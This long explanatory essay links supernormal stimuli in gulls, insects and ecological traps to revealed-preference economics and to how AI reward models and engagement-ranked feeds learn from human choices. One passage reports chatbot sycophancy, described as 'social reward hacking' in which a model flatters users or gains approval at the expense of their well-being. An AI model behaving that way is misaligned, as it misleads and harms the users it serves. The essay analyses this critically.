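# Supernormal stimuli and the limits of aligning AI to revealed preferences

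## Supernormal stimuli, revealed preference and how AI learns from choices

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. The standard example comes from gulls. A newly hatched chick pecks at the red spot on a parent's bill, which makes the parent regurgitate food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who studied animal behaviour, and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks peck more at a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip than at a model of the parent's head, even though the rod hardly resembles a parent. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, studied the same effect with painted knitting needles. The gull data are messier than the textbook version, and *Tinbergen revisited* points this out for the colour of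 the bill patch.

The chick cannot see the food inside its parent, so it pecks at the red spot on the parent's bill, which in a gull colony goes with food. The spot is a cue, a perceptible feature that an animal or person uses as a sign of something important it cannot perceive directly. Pecking is the response, and the meal is the benefit. The rod supplies a stronger cue but no meal. Pecking is therefore an exploitable response, one that a cue can trigger without delivering the benefit the cue used to signal.

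Ross-Smith describes two usual evolutionary explanations for why chicks prefer painted rods. The first is that the preference is a by-product. Natural selection shaped how chicks respond to the fairly small number of stimuli their ancestors met, but not to anything else, so a bias can stay hidden until somebody builds an object that triggers it. The second is that the preference carries over from a different task, such as finding food, since worms and small fish can also be thin, reddish and striped. Her experiments gave some support to the food explanation but could not rule out the by-product one.

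Pecking at a knitting needle for a few minutes did a chick very little harm, but the harm can be greater when an animal's whole environment has changed. An evolutionary mismatch is a difference between the environment in which a trait evolved and the one in which it now operates. In an evolutionary trap, a once reliable cue now leads an animal to a worse option. The trap is severe when the animal prefers that option to a better one that is available.

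### From gulls to people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, applied the idea of supernormal stimuli to consumer goods in a post called "Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization", dated 16 March 2007 on GreaterWrong. He gave the example of a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food our ancestors could find. Sweetness used to go with nourishment, but manufacturers can now supply it alone, and people cannot taste whether a sweet food is nourishing. Yudkowsky also argued that competition gives sellers a reason to keep strengthening a stimulus after it has begun to harm buyers, because a video game that is slightly harder to put down than its rivals may take a large share of their players.

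In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), the psychologist Deirdre Barrett of Harvard Medical School argues that human instincts for food, sex and territory developed for life on the savannah and are now triggered by modern products such as sugary drinks, French fries, huge-eyed stuffed animals, pornography and television. Animals encounter supernormal stimuli mostly in experiments, whereas people make their own. Barrett's remedy is self-control, which she thinks our large brains make possible once we recognise what is happening. Her summary of the book cites experiments on birds, fish and butterflies but gives only examples for people, including atomic bombs and the wars of the last century. The analogy with animals might hold well for soft drinks but badly for wars.

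*The age of superstimuli* (2018), a blog essay, compares this picture of people as "primates constantly faced with superstimuli" with the economist's picture of agents who make broadly rational choices, and treats each as useful in some ways and misleading in others. The economist's picture includes a precise account of what an observer can infer from a choice, and much machine learning depends on some version of that account.

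### What a choice reveals

A revealed preference is a ranking of options inferred from what someone chooses. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. Economists of the time explained purchases by utility, a number that stands for how highly a person ranks an option, and most of them thought that nobody could measure it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that Samuelson wanted to get rid of "the last vestiges of utility analysis" and derive the same conclusions from observable choices alone. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* describes a more practical goal, which was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Judging whether consumers are better off requires some assumption that their purchases do them good, while describing their buying patterns does not.

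According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a shopper who buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y reveals a preference for x over y. She could have afforded y if p·x ≥ p·y, where p is the prices on the day, meaning that y cost no more than she spent.

Samuelson added a test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper ranks x over y in one choice, she should not rank y over x in another. Suppose apples cost £1 and biscuits £2, and she spends £10 on two apples and four biscuits. Four apples and two biscuits would have cost £8, so she could have bought those instead. A week later the prices have swapped, and she spends £10 on four apples and two biscuits, although last week's basket would cost only £8. She has ranked each basket above the other, so no single ranking fits both purchases.

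Later economists tightened and then relaxed the test. Houthakker showed in 1950 that it must also exclude longer loops, such as choosing x over y, y over z and z over x. In 1967 Afriat dealt with the realistic case of a finite list of purchases. The condition now called the generalised axiom requires that if a chain of choices ranks one basket at least as high as another, the shopper never buys the second when the first is strictly cheaper. Afriat proved that the purchases maximise some utility function if and only if they meet this condition, leaving aside the trivial function that rates everything equally.

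So the theory requires only consistency. A chick that always pecked at the banded rod rather than the head would satisfy the weak axiom, and an observer could write down a utility function for it that gives the rod the highest value.

A person can fail the test without being confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home, but who goes home on the next visit, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest has violated the axiom but behaved sensibly, because the offer of cocaine gave the guest new information about the friend.

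Choices also depend on what the chooser believes. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's next meal badly. Like the chick, Sam responds to how a thing looks, but Sam would stop if told what was in the bowl. People who eat candy bars mostly know what is in them, and they keep eating them. Correcting for false beliefs will therefore not remove every case in which a cue no longer indicates a benefit.

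### How three kinds of system learn from behaviour

Designers of AI systems need to infer what people want because they often cannot write it down. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that rates the result, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. In chess, the reward is easy to specify. For a chatbot, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, everything in the problem can be formally specified except the reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the new state is the text with that piece added. Nobody has a formula for "helpful", so the reward has to come from data about people.

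**Inverse reinforcement learning** infers the goal that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell flipped the problem in 2000, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* puts it. Suppose a commuter walks home by the river every day, although the main road is ten minutes shorter. The algorithm considers possible rewards and keeps those under which no other route is better. It can infer that something about the river route is worth at least ten minutes to her, but not whether she likes the water or dislikes the traffic. A reward of zero for everything would also fit, since all routes would then be equally good. Ng and Russell's paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore begins by characterising the whole set of rewards that fit a given behaviour.

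The same paper assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, and it lists finding the reward that "a natural system" optimises as one possible use. A gull chick is a natural system. A learner that watched a chick choose between rod and head, and assumed its choices were optimal, would infer a reward for pecking at banded rods, and that reward need not involve food.

Researchers are still developing the method for language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) train a small classifier to tell expert-written answers from the model's own, using a handful of measurable features of each response. The classifier then provides the reward, which is higher when the features of the model's answers look more like those of the experts' answers.

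**Ranked feeds** learn from engagement, the measured use of a product, such as clicks, watching time, replies and return visits. The operator records what users did with past items, trains a model to predict what each user will do with a new one, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the items with the highest scores at the top. Suppose the score is the chance of a click plus five times the chance of a reply. A post with a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, so it ranks above a post with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply, which scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The operator chose the weight of five, but the probabilities were learned from users' behaviour. What users do with the new ranking becomes the data for the next round of training. Real feeds use many more inputs, but a simple feed like this one treats a click much as Samuelson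 treated a purchase.

**Reward models** learn from comparisons. A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons or ratings to predict which outputs people will approve, and then used to train another model. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. To turn many such picks into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

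P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1 and the probability of picking A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability as 2 and 1. Training works backwards from people's choices to the scores. If 73 people in 100 picked A, the scores that make those picks most probable are about 1 apart. Training fits the model to many pairs at once, and the model learns to score answers that nobody has compared.

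In a second step, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Wiliński and colleagues explain that developers also have models imitate expert demonstrations, and that an automatic verifier can supply the reward for tasks with checkable results, such as much of mathematics. AI systems can also replace the human judges. Some basic theory remains to be worked out. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) covers methods that steer a model's answers at the moment of use. It notes that earlier theory on these methods assumed a reasonably good reward model, and it examines which rewards can be learned from preference data.

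### The problem stated simply

Suppose each option has a cue of strength c and a benefit of size b, and a person's response, R, rises with c. In the old environment, c and b went together, so people who followed the stronger cue usually got the larger benefit. A system that chooses or manufactures whichever option gets the largest R will raise c. Whether b also rises depends on how the system raises c, and we can't tell from R alone whether b has risen.

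Suppose three wild fruits have sweetness 1, 2 and 3 and food value 1, 2 and 3, so anyone who picks the sweetest also picks the most nourishing. If a manufactured sweet with sweetness 8 and food value 1 is added, the same habit leads people to pick the sweet. A learner fitted to their choices will correctly predict that they would pick something with sweetness 9 over the sweet.

The learner in this example has learned the picks correctly. The Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli* entry, which brought Yudkowsky's candy bar example into discussions of AI alignment, refers readers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Usually the designer's measure differs from what people respond to, and a more accurate measure helps. Here, a person's response differs from what benefits them. More comparisons and a larger reward model will give a better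 estimate of how R depends on c, but may get no closer to b.

How much trouble this causes depends on facts that the formulation leaves open. If the easiest way to strengthen the cue is to supply more of the benefit, maximising the response is harmless and perhaps very good. For example, the easiest way for a writer to seem clear may be to write clearly. The response may also level off. Ross-Smith notes that animals' preferences for exaggerated stimuli have a direction but need not be open-ended, in which case a maximiser would stop at the peak rather than keep strengthening the cue. People can also notice that a cue has misled them.

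For chatbots, one plausible cue is agreement. Someone who agrees with you has often understood you and wishes you well, but a model can agree without understanding you or wishing you well. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they like to hear, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes sycophancy as a by-product of training models to maximise user approval. It classes sycophancy as a form of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term psychological well-being.

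### Four candidate targets

If the response is an unreliable guide to the benefit, a designer has to decide what a system should aim at. There are four main candidates. The first is revealed preferences, which means giving people more of what they choose. The second is stated preferences, the ranking people give when asked what they want or value. The third is reflective preferences, what a person would want, or want to want, after informed and calm reflection. The fourth is something other than preference, either well-being, which is how well a person's life goes for them whether or not this matches their choices, or norms for how a system in its position ought to treat people.

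The further an alignment target is from a person's actual choices, the more someone else has to judge on that person's behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that there seems to be no easy way to work out, from a person's preferences and circumstances, what they would prefer on ideal reflection. It adds that if other people decide which of someone's preferences count towards their welfare, it will be hard to avoid paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for their own good.

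The training methods also don't correspond neatly to the targets. A click is only a choice, but a rater who compares two responses is both choosing between them and answering a question about which is better. The encyclopedia describes two ways to interpret the rater's answer, either as more behaviour or as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind.

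## Animals that prefer what harms them

Biologists can measure the results of an animal's choice by counting the eggs that hatch, the nestlings that fledge, and the adults that survive the season. The best-known experiments on supernormal stimuli measured how strongly animals responded, but did little to establish how much the response harmed them.

### Gulls, eggs and beer bottles

Tinbergen and Perdeck also showed herring gull chicks a series of slightly altered model heads, and a long, narrow bill drew extra pecks. They did not test the rod's advantage statistically, but Ross-Smith did, using 31 lesser black-backed gull chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. In 30 seconds the chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average and a card model of a gull's head in profile 17.1 times. In two further tests with 22 chicks each, the averages were 20.9 against 10.4 and 22.0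 against 20.1. The last difference could easily be due to chance. Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks in that test pecked more at everything because nearly all the models they saw were very attractive. The preference seems real, but its size depends a good deal on what else a chick has just seen.

Ross-Smith also tested which features of the rod attract pecks by adding them one at a time to the ordinary model head. White stripes added 6.7 pecks, red colouring 3.5, extra length 0.6 and thinness 0.1, although only the effect of the stripes was statistically clear. These effects total about 11 pecks, close to the 10.5 by which the complete rod beat the ordinary head. The chicks behaved as if they were adding up separate features rather than comparing what they saw with a picture of a parent. That would explain how a knitting needle can attract more pecks than a head it does not resemble. However,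 the effects did not subtract in the same way. When Ross-Smith removed single features from a model that had all four, most of the reduced models drew nearly as many pecks as the rod.

Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation was that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the bill looks thin and the red spot looks long. But when Ross-Smith made a card model of that view, chicks pecked it no more than they pecked the head in profile. Chicks of several species whose parents have no red spot also prefer exaggerated models. One is the laughing gull, which Jack Hailman tested using Tinbergen and Perdeck's method of counting pecks at cardboard heads.

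Tinbergen had tested the red spot itself in 1947 by showing wild chicks model heads with patches of different colours. Biologists have cited the result ever since as proof of a preference for red. For *Tinbergen revisited*, Carel ten Cate and colleagues re-examined the original figures and found that the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to a mistake in his method, because he had presented the red-patched model more often than any other. He adjusted his data to compensate but never ran the corrected experiment.

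Ten Cate's team ran both versions with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red patch more often than the rest, it again failed to come first, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the other models kept the same order. Tinbergen's adjustment was therefore about right, though he had no experiment to support it. In a *Nature* news report reproduced on the blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, John Whitfield compared the study to an anecdote that became "slightly more legendary" each time Tinbergen told it. In a companion paper, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces, ten Cate considers whether Tinbergen's expectations influenced the changes. None of this affects the red rod, which comes from the 1950 study and which Ross-Smith tested separately.

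Adult gulls make similar errors with eggs. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* recounts how Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, studied how gulls recognise their own eggs. In the 1950s and 1960s he made about two hundred dummies, including glass, square and giant eggs, and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. He and his students replaced real eggs with the dummies or put the dummies beside the nest. Gulls ignored flat eggs and had little interest in square ones, but they tried hard to get large blocks with rounded corners back into the nest. According to the museum, the birds were largely indifferent to spots and colour. Ross-Smith, reviewing the wider literature, lists both size and colour among the features of eggs that can draw a supernormal response from incubating birds.

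The most quoted case outside birds is a 1983 report by Gwynne and Rentz of male beetles trying to mate with beer bottles. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, a review of how animals cope with rapid environmental change, cites it as an example of how animals can lose out by responding to something neutral. The bottle does the beetle no direct harm, but he spends time and energy on it that he could have spent on real females. How much he loses depends on how many females he would otherwise have found, which has to be measured separately.

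### Why exaggeration works

Animals can learn to prefer exaggerated stimuli. Psychologists train an animal on two stimuli that differ along one dimension, rewarding it for responding to only one of them. When they then test a wider range, the animal often responds most strongly to a new stimulus that lies past the rewarded one, farther from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this effect peak shift.

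A made-up example shows how an animal can come to prefer a stimulus more extreme than the one it was rewarded for. A hen gets grain for pecking at a 5 cm line and none for pecking at a 4 cm line. Suppose the grain adds 10 points to her tendency to peck at 5 cm, and 2 fewer for each centimetre of difference from that length. Getting no grain at 4 cm subtracts 6 points there, and 3 fewer for each centimetre of difference. Her tendency to peck is then 8 − 6 = 2 at 4 cm, 10 − 3 = 7 at 5 cm, 8 − 0 = 8 at 6 cm and 6 − 0 = 6 at 7 cm. She pecks most at the 6 cm line, although she has never been fed for doing so, because her experience with the 4 cm line still reduces her pecking at 5 cm but no longer does at 6 cm.

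Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, distinguish peak shift from an open-ended response, which does not decline anywhere in the range the experimenter considers. A wider range might reveal a peak. When Ross-Smith gave 54 chicks rods of seven thicknesses, they pecked about 13 times at the 1 mm rod, nearly 19 times at the 3 mm and 4.5 mm rods, and about 16 times at the 12 mm rod. If the thickest rod had been 4.5 mm, the response would have looked open-ended.

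Incubator chicks peck at the rod within hours of hatching, so training cannot be the whole explanation. According to the by-product explanation, selection against a preference for extremes is weak or absent when those extremes never occur. Suppose that a bird's own eggs are between 6 and 8 cm long, and that the smaller round things near its nest are pebbles. A bird that always prefers the larger object will keep its eggs and leave the pebbles, and so will a bird whose preference peaks at 7 cm and then declines. The two behave differently only if somebody puts a 15 cm egg beside the nest, so otherwise neither leaves more offspring than the other. It would be surprising if every response began to decline exactly at the limit of what the species had encountered.

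Simulated neural networks have shown the same bias. Such a network multiplies the features of a pattern by adjustable weights to produce a response. Researchers select or train the weights so that the network responds strongly to one class of patterns and weakly to others. If the target class has longer tails, the network tends to develop a positive weight on tail length, and a tail longer than any in the training set will then produce a still stronger response. Ross-Smith describes models by Arak and Enquist from 1993 in which biases of this kind pushed signals towards supernormal forms for no adaptive reason. Lindsay and colleagues cite later "virtual evolution" experiments in which biases like those measured in real animals were enough to drive exaggeration. These simulations don't show that a gull chick's brain works this way, but they do show that a simple recognition system can produce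 the effect without special machinery, which makes it less surprising to find it in fish, frogs, moths and birds.

A bias towards exaggeration can be harmless. Female widowbirds respond more strongly to males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened, but a female who picks such a male may raise as many young as her neighbours. Lindsay and colleagues note that a bias can be adaptive, neutral, or harmful in one setting but beneficial enough in another to make up for it. To say that responding to a cue harms an animal, one needs to know how the animal would have done with the alternative.

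### What it takes to prove a trap

Ecologists have worked on this problem for habitats. An animal deciding where to nest goes by cues such as the density of shrubs. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap in the choice of habitat. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, set three requirements for demonstrating one:

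1. The animals prefer one habitat to another, or like the two equally.
2. A reasonable measure of individual fitness, such as survival or the number of young, differs between the habitats.
3. Fitness is lower in the habitat that the animals prefer, or in one of the two that they like equally.

The two possibilities in the first requirement correspond to two kinds of trap. Suppose a bird judges habitat by its shrubs, and conservationists plant shrubs in a poor site until it looks like a good one. The birds can no longer tell the sites apart and settle in both, which makes an equal-preference trap. If the planting goes further, so that the poor site has more shrubs than any natural one, the birds will choose it over the good site, and the trap is severe. With 100 pairs, three surviving young per pair in the good site and one in the poor site, an even split produces 200 young. If every pair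 moves to the poor site, they produce 100. (This ignores crowding, which would narrow the gap.)

A trap can also arise without a supernormal stimulus, when the cue stays the same but the habitat gets worse. Robertson and Hutto imagine foresters who spray a wood against insects. The leaves stay green, so a bird that uses green leaves to predict where insects will appear settles there as readily as before. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the bird may even prefer the sprayed wood.

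Robertson and Hutto applied their test to 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or had been cited as showing one. Only eight contained a reasonable measure of preference, and five met all three requirements. The most common shortcut, used in 18 papers, was to treat the density of animals or nests as a sign of preference. Density can mislead because dominant animals may keep the best places for themselves and crowd the rest into worse ones. A biologist who counted animals would then conclude that the species prefers the worse places. Five other studies put out artificial nests and counted how many of them predators robbed. This measures danger but not preference, because no bird chose the sites. Robertson and Hutto acknowledge that many of the 45 studies had other aims, so failing the test did not make them bad studies.

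They suggest better ways to measure preference. One is to record the order in which migrating birds fill habitats, since the first to arrive have the widest choice. Others are to record where dominant animals settle and whether they return the next year. The best method is an experiment that offers animals the options side by side.

The five studies that passed describe varied traps. Mayflies laid their eggs on asphalt, which looks more like water to them than real water does, and all the eggs died. Dragonflies flew to pools of waste oil even when there was water nearby, stuck to the surface and died. In an experiment with cleared patches of forest, older male indigo buntings preferred the patches with the most edge and returned to them in later years, but pairs there raised fewer young, probably because edges also attract nest predators. Blackcaps settled first in a plantation of an exotic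 tree and lost more nests there than blackcaps in natural forest did. These four traps were severe. Chestnut-collared longspurs, a grassland bird, showed no preference between native grassland and fields of an introduced plant but did worse in the introduced plant, so theirs was an equal-preference trap. Robertson and Hutto did not consider the evidence from the blackcap and longspur studies strong, because those studies compared too few sites.

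An earlier review concluded that traps, in which animals prefer what harms them, are rare, hard to detect, or both. By 2013 a later review had counted more than 50. People had created all of them by accident and noticed only afterwards.

### Flies and polarised light

*Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* (Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues, 2018) examined how widely insects share the mayfly's weakness, using flies whose larvae live in water. These flies find water by polarised light. Sunlight vibrates in every direction across its line of travel, but light reflected off a smooth water surface vibrates mainly horizontally, and the flies' eyes can detect this. For most of their history, hardly anything else on land produced the same effect. Natural water polarises about 30 to 80% of the light it reflects, while asphalt, glass buildings, cars and solar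 panels often polarise 95 to 100%.

The team painted trays in five shades from white to black and filled them with salad oil, which reflects light and traps whatever lands on it. The white tray polarised 16% of the light it reflected, less than water does. Two grey trays, at 28% and 51%, resembled natural water. A dark grey tray, at 87%, and a black one, at 99%, polarised more of the light than anything in nature does. At each of five tributaries of the Hudson River in New York State, the team placed one row of all five trays at each of three distances from the bank (5, 10 and 50 metres). They trapped for two hours around sunset on three visits to each site in May and June 2012. Every 20 minutes they rearranged the trays within each row so that no shade had the best spot throughout.

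The researchers caught 6,720 flies from 12 families, seven of which were numerous enough to analyse. The catch rose with polarisation in all seven. The tray at 51% drew more flies than the paler ones, as one would expect of animals looking for water, but the trays at 87% and 99%, levels no river could match, drew the most. Because non-biting midges made up over two fifths of the total, the team also calculated a combined index that gave each family equal weight, and it showed the same pattern.

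Biting midges and long-legged flies were an exception at the top of the range, as they were less common in the black tray than in the dark grey one. Robertson and colleagues trace this dip to the row 10 metres from the river. In the other two rows, these families followed the general rule. Evolved avoidance, which one would expect in a population long harmed by the strongest polarisers, fits this pattern poorly because it should appear at every distance and first in cities, whereas these were thinly populated, wooded valleys. The team left the dip unexplained. Distance from the river also changed how steeply the catch rose in several families, in ways that fit no single mechanism.

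Darker trays differ from paler ones in brightness as well as polarisation, so the flies might have been avoiding bright surfaces. Robertson and colleagues think this unlikely, because some aquatic insects are attracted to bright unpolarised light. The objection is also weakened because polarisation is already known to guide these insects to water.

All five trays held oil that killed whatever landed in them, so the catch shows which surface the flies preferred but not which would have been better for them. A learning algorithm that saw only the catch would have the same gap in its evidence. Robertson and colleagues cite the 1998 mayfly study by Kriska and colleagues, along with several later studies, as evidence that eggs laid on artificial polarisers dry out and die. Extending this to the seven families of flies is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the team counted families as aquatic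 only if their larvae typically need water. It is still unclear whether these losses have reduced any insect population.

### Where the effect fails

Cuckoos are the standard natural example of a supernormal stimulus. In a reed warbler's nest, a single cuckoo chick's begging calls stimulate the foster parents as much as the calls of a whole brood of their own. Red-winged blackbirds also bring more food when they hear cuckoo calls. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, expected barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, to respond the same way. They placed a speaker near swallow nests in north-eastern China and counted feeding visits during an hour each of silence, swallow chicks begging and cuckoo chicks begging. In the last year of the study, they added recordings of a cuckoo that swallows had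 raised.

Males fed their young less often during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females fed less only when they heard cuckoos that warblers had raised. The team played the cuckoo calls a few decibels more quietly than the swallow calls, and the swallow-raised cuckoo calls came from a single bird recorded on a phone. The lower volume could help explain why the cuckoo calls did worse than the swallow calls, but it is unlikely to explain why they did worse than silence. The silent hour always came first, so the parents may also have changed their behaviour as the day went on, although the team included playback order in its analysis. On balance, the result suggests that a call can be supernormal for one species and off-putting for another. A cuckoo's call exploits the particular way its usual hosts respond to their own chicks, rather than relying only on being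 loud or insistent.

Animals may also learn to avoid a stimulus. According to *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, an animal has to notice the cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and connect the two before it can change its behaviour. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, can do this with poisonous cane toads. A quoll that eats a small toad and survives the illness will then avoid large toads, which could kill it. Ross-Smith's gull chicks also quickly adjusted their pecking with experience.

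Many traps, however, prevent animals from learning to avoid them. A dragonfly that lands on oil never gets to choose again. A frog that lays its eggs in a pond and leaves will not be there when the pond dries out, so it cannot learn to choose a deeper one next year. An animal whose food has always varied in quality may treat a run of bad meals as bad luck and keep eating the same food. Learning can even lead an animal into a trap. Gannets have learnt to follow fishing boats for the fish that crews throw overboard. These fish are easy food for adults but a poor diet for chicks, and to give them up the birds would have to learn to avoid something that rewards them every time. The same review describes the human appetite for sugar and fat as a trap that persists despite human intelligence.

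### Telling an error from a preference

One of the eight studies with a sound measure of preference concerned goldeneyes, a kind of duck. Females preferred nest sites close to the shore and the forest edge, and the researchers found no sign that this harmed them. The goldeneyes' choice of nest sites and the mayflies' choice of asphalt are the same kind of evidence, because both species passed over an alternative. To find out which preference is harmful, researchers have to count the eggs that hatch.

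That count has to be made independently of the animals' choices. If biologists had defined the best surface for a mayfly as the one that attracts the most mayflies, asphalt would have rated highly, and watching which surfaces mayflies chose could not have revealed the mistake. Robertson and Hutto's third requirement can be tested only because the second supplies a separate measure.

To show that a choice was a mistake, one needs a measure of benefit that does not come from the choice itself. For animals, that measure is usually survival or the number of young. It can mislead, because a nest site that does badly in one season may be the best choice over a lifetime, and Robertson and Hutto warn against reading too much into a single year. The number of young also doesn't measure how well a mayfly's life goes. Judging people's choices requires an independent measure too, but a count of surviving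 offspring is not a suitable one.

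## The case for learning from what people choose

Defenders of choice think that people are the best judges of how their own lives are going. A mayfly cannot find out what became of its eggs, but a shopper knows how she felt after last week's purchases. She also knows her budget and her tastes, and an outside observer knows very little of this.

Choices are also attractive as data. People make them all the time, and a supermarket or website can record millions without asking any questions. Most choices involve giving up money, time or another option, which makes them harder to fake than words. For example, it is easier to say in a survey that you love documentaries than to spend an evening watching one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) mostly criticises the approach but grants it further advantages. A machine that learns from behaviour can respond in real time,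 can avoid doing things that nobody wanted, and uses data that is available. The designer also needs no view about how people should live, so authority stays with the person.

The argument that choices reveal preferences because people give something up to make them is much stronger for choices like buying a house, which commits the buyer for years, than for clicks, which take almost no effort. AI developers have far more data on clicks than on house purchases.

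### Why some economists want no other data

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took the most uncompromising position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, an essay of 2008. Their target was neuroeconomics, which brings evidence about the brain into economics. Some of its supporters wanted economists to judge welfare by "true utility", meaning what makes people happy, instead of the "choice utility" that governs what they choose. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject Gul and Pesendorfer's view but set it out as three claims:

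- Economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices.
- Two theories that imply the same choices have the same content.
- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some objective.

An economist who wants to know how a sugar tax will change purchases needs a model of purchases. If the model makes no assumptions about the brain, a brain scan cannot refute it. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, the slides of a talk on this work, adds that the economist's notion of welfare is a definition rather than a theory, so critics can replace it but not disprove it. Gul and Pesendorfer allow some use of psychology. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they say that economists commonly use psychological insights as inspiration for models.

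People also choose which options to have later, and those choices can reveal what they expect to want. The slides use a model that David Kreps published in 1979. Suppose a woman has an even chance of winning a lottery. An expensive car would be worth 10 to her if she wins and 0 if she loses, and buying nothing would be worth 4 either way. Committing now to the car is worth 5 on average, and committing to buy nothing is worth 4. Keeping both options open until the draw is worth (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. If she pays to keep both open, an economist can infer from that choice alone that she is unsure what she will want. Someone who pays to have an option removed may be revealing that she expects it to tempt her.

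Dietrich and List reply that a science's evidence is different from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, and economists can study purchases to learn what people want. They also see no reason to decide in advance what counts as evidence, since instruments improve and verbal reports are already available. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further and argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because part of its content cannot be revealed by any choice procedure.

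Gul and Pesendorfer were writing about how to do economics, so their argument from definition gives little help to a designer deciding what an AI system should aim at. The designer could define welfare as whatever people choose, but doing so would hide mistakes like the mayfly's.

### Addiction as a consistent plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that addiction, which looks like the plainest case of people choosing what harms them, is usually rational, even when it is strong. By "rational" they meant that the addict follows a consistent plan to get the most utility over time.

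In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends on her consumption of the addictive good, c, on everything else she consumes, and on a stock of past consumption, S. In the simplest version the stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is the speed at which the effects of past consumption wear off. With a harmful good such as cigarettes, a larger stock lowers her utility and may lower her earnings. It can also increase the extra satisfaction she gets from one more cigarette. She therefore weighs that satisfaction against a "full price", which is the price in the shop plus the money value of the future harm.

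Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. This happens when past smoking raises the value of the next cigarette by more than it raises the full price. Near a steady level of smoking, the condition is

(σ + 2δ) × α_cs > −α_ss

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, α_cs is how much a larger stock adds to the value of another cigarette, and −α_ss is how quickly the damage from each addition to the stock grows. A person who cares less about the future has a higher σ, so she is more easily addicted to harmful goods.

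Suppose, using made-up numbers, that half of a smoker's stock S wears off each week and her best plan is to smoke 0.8S − 3 packs a week. At a stock of 10 she smokes 5 packs, which exactly replaces what wears off. At a stock of 11 she smokes 5.8 packs, then 6.0, then 6.4, and the habit grows. At a stock of 9 she smokes 4.2, then 4.0, then 3.6, and eventually stops. A stressful month could move her from quitting to smoking more each week, and she would continue after the stress had passed. Becker and Murphy use the same reasoning to explain why people end strong addictions abruptly. When present and future smoking reinforce each other strongly enough, cutting down slowly is worse than either continuing or stopping at once.

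We can test the theory by checking whether smokers respond to a price increase before it happens. If the government announces in January that cigarettes will cost more in July, a forward-looking smoker cuts down in January to avoid building up a habit that will soon be more expensive, while a short-sighted smoker changes nothing until July. Some later studies found this early response, although others have challenged the theory's assumptions and predictions.

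Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health had made cigarette consumption per person 34% lower by 1975, and consumption of tar and nicotine 45% lower. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, although the worst harm to them was decades away. These figures are strong evidence against the idea that smokers never think about the future. They don't show that smokers give the future enough weight, and Becker and Murphy accept that those who carried on may have been more short-sighted than those who quit.

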